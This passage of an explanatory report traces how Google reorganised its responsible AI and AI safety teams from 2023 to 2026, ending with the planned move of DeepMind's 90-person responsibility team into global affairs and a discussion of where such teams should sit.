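| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Go to Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 (planned) | Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team | Goes to global affairs |

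### The 2023 merger

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the lab where Gebru had worked, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined lab. Pichai said it would speed up the company's progress in AI, and Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind.

Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis called this an "elevated role" in *Google DeepMind*, but two people familiar with the matter told Fortune that he was moving out of management. Both may be accurate, since a chief scientist can have a grand title and lead important projects without running a division.

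Croak's organisation stayed in Google Research rather than joining the new lab. Pichai listed responsible AI among the subjects the division would keep, along with algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. Google Research now reported to James Manyika, who already ran Google's Technology and Society teams. Dean, who had defended Gebru's exit, therefore no longer ran the division where Croak's researchers worked, though he still advised it as chief scientist.

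The merger also put Croak's researchers further from the people whose work they studied. They had been in the same division as Brain's model builders, but now they reported to Manyika while the builders reported to Hassabis. Pichai didn't mention this drawback in 2023, but a year later he moved responsible AI teams to bring them closer to the models.

### Responsible Innovation loses its leader

Jen Gennai set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity because it wanted "more centralized governance" of its AI projects.

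In January 2024 Google split up the team. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Gennai left her post suddenly and 90% of her staff moved to Trust and Safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. That was about 27 people, based on Dave's count of the team. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects the previous year, or roughly 17 per member.

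Google said the change would bring this work to the centre of its trust and safety efforts. Employees doubted that Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly, and Digital Watch noted that it was unclear how the reviews would continue. The choice of department made some sense, because Gennai had worked in Trust and Safety before she founded the team, and people who deal with abuse every day know a lot about how products go wrong. But reviewers applying the AI Principles could also ask whether Google should build something at all, and a department that deals with abuse of existing services has less reason to ask that.

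Trust and Safety was part of global affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Gennai's staff may already have been in that division, because an undated conference biography, Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, lists her as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs" and describes her as still leading the team. If the biography is right, most of the staff moved from one part of global affairs to another. Either way, Google was placing AI responsibility staff in the same division as its lobbyists more than two years before the dispute over the DeepMind team.

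### Closer to the models

In April 2024 Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the move would make it clearer who was accountable for what, and help model builders, product teams and users learn from one another.

In the same note, Pichai moved all of Google Research's work on building large models into Google DeepMind. Responsible AI researchers who stayed in Google Research would have been studying models built almost entirely in another division. Pichai also narrowed Google Research's mandate to computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and "applied science and society". He no longer listed responsible AI, which he had named as one of the division's subjects in 2023.

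Researchers who work near the developers can hear about a model early and test it while there is still time to change it. Joining the lab wouldn't necessarily give the researchers more authority, but it would put them in the same organisation as the people they most needed to persuade. Pichai also said Google was standardising the requirements for launching AI features. That could help more than moving the researchers, since a fixed requirement applies even to a team that doesn't want advice.

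The drawback was that the researchers would now work for the lab whose models they had to criticise. Hassabis was responsible for making Gemini competitive as well as safe, so a finding that delayed a release would be awkward for him.

Pichai announced at the same time that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. So even in 2024 Google was splitting its responsibility staff between the lab and a department in global affairs.

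### Croak's later role

Pichai didn't name Croak in the note or list the teams that would move. If every responsible AI team had gone to Google DeepMind, she would have had to move with them or lose most of her organisation. But she still had her role in late August 2026, when TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026), a profile in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, called her Google's vice president for responsible AI and human-centred technology. NCWIT (2026), an American group that promotes women in computing, used the same title when it honoured her that year.

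However, another NCWIT page, *Marian Rogers Croak*, gives her title as "Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML" (machine learning). The page mentions her 2026 awards, so someone has updated it since 2024, when Pichai left foundational machine learning with Google Research. She may have taken on some of that division's other work, or one of the NCWIT pages may be wrong.

Other signs suggest that part of her organisation stayed in Google Research. The division's website has a page for Croak's team (Google Research's *Responsible AI*). In March 2023, Google Research (2023) described the Impact Lab, which studies the social and human rights effects of AI, as part of the Responsible AI team. The Council on Competitiveness' biography of the lab's head, *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, places the lab in Google Research and doesn't mention DeepMind. The team page and the biography are undated,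 so either could predate the 2024 move.

At least one senior researcher, Meredith Ringel Morris, directed People + AI Research in Google's Responsible AI organisation and later became a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris*. Her biography doesn't give the date or reason for the move. The titles and team pages suggest that Google moved some of Croak's teams in 2024 and left others with her, but Google hasn't published a list confirming this.

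Croak told TIME that she wanted people to compare AI models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value as well as by technical benchmarks. She also said AI should "not default to automation" but assist people. The magazine reported that research on such measures was already contributing to Google's models. This is quite different from the work she described in 2021, when her main example was a fault in a medical algorithm. TIME's profile of her is short and friendly, and the magazine disclosed a technology partnership with Google.

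By 2026 other executives were presenting Google's responsible AI work to the public. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, wrote the foreword to that year's progress report, as AI Magazine (2026) noted. Pichai had moved responsibility teams into their two departments in 2024.

### The team of 90

In early August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and reported to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, and Google would invest in it.

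Pichai said the changes would let Google move faster on its models while Hassabis concentrated on the longer-term future of AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) was harsher, describing a lab in serious trouble.

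Later that month Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the news that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs. She had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, published the fullest retelling of her report, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The article described the transfer as part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google.

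The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which broadly means checking whether a model could help someone make or use such a weapon. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) lists radiological risks as well. The team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent and leave them worse at detecting threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know which questions to ask. Several were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams that would stay in the lab. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that Google refused. Companies have an ordinary reason to refuse such requests, since a team that loses its best people during a move may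 not recover. Still, the refusals meant that researchers who thought their jobs required being in the lab had to leave it.

Google said many of its teams worked on AI safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. King, who led the team, said it would keep its access, computing resources and headcount.

King's assurance answers much of the worry about resources, but access is harder to guarantee. A researcher with permission to test every version of Gemini can still miss the conversation in which a developer mentions that a model has started behaving strangely. Keeping the same number of people and computers also doesn't determine who decides whether the team may publish an unwelcome result.

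The team was due to move in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google is not known to have confirmed that the move happened or described how the team has worked since.

Staff may be reluctant to fill that gap. In November, DeepMind employees in London objected to a non-disparagement agreement that many had signed as a condition of their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which cites an article in The Washington Post. One employee said that even if Google couldn't enforce the agreement, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The protest wasn't about the responsibility team, but if King's promises failed, employees bound by such an agreement would have to think hard before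 saying so in public.

### Were they Croak's researchers?

No public source shows that the 90 people in King's team were what remained of Croak's organisation, and Croak still had her own title in the week the Journal's story appeared. Subtracting 90 from her target of 200 therefore does not show how many staff were gone.

The two groups also did different work. Croak's researchers were best known for studying bias, documenting models and building tools for product teams, while the team of 90 tested for weapons risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Some overlap in staff is likely, because Google moved responsible AI teams to the lab in 2024 and a few of those researchers may well have joined King. Counting them would require staff lists from before and after the move.

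### Where should such a team sit?

In 2024, Pichai said that responsible AI researchers should be close to where Google builds its models. The worried staff made much the same argument in 2026, saying that leaving the lab would make their work harder. Google's new explanation was about the responsibility teams being close to one another. Google is not known to have explained publicly why being close to the developers had become less important.

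There is a reasonable case for the change. Trust and Safety had been testing AI products from within global affairs since at least 2024, so the DeepMind team would join colleagues who did related work. Together they might spot a problem that appears in both Search and the Gemini app, or avoid building the same test twice. The team would also no longer work under Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for getting Gemini released. For a similar reason, companies often keep auditors out of the departments they audit.

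Global affairs has a conflict of interest, because part of its job is to persuade governments to treat Google favourably. Evidence that a chatbot harms some users' mental health would help an engineer fix it, but could be very inconvenient for a lobbyist arguing against a new law. The conflict is probably milder for weapons testing than for psychological research, because governments want companies to test for weapons risks and the policy staff benefit from showing that Google does it well.

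Google's history gives some reason for concern. The "sensitive topics" review had already given policy staff a say in some research, and after the 2026 move the researchers would work for the policy division.

But neither location gave earlier teams much power. By Lemoine's account, product teams could ignore Croak's organisation in the research division, and being in the compliance office didn't help Responsible Innovation's reviewers stop Bard. The cloud division's committee was the clearest case of reviewers who could block a project. Google does not appear to have said whether the team of 90 can hold back a Gemini release, either from inside the lab or from global affairs.
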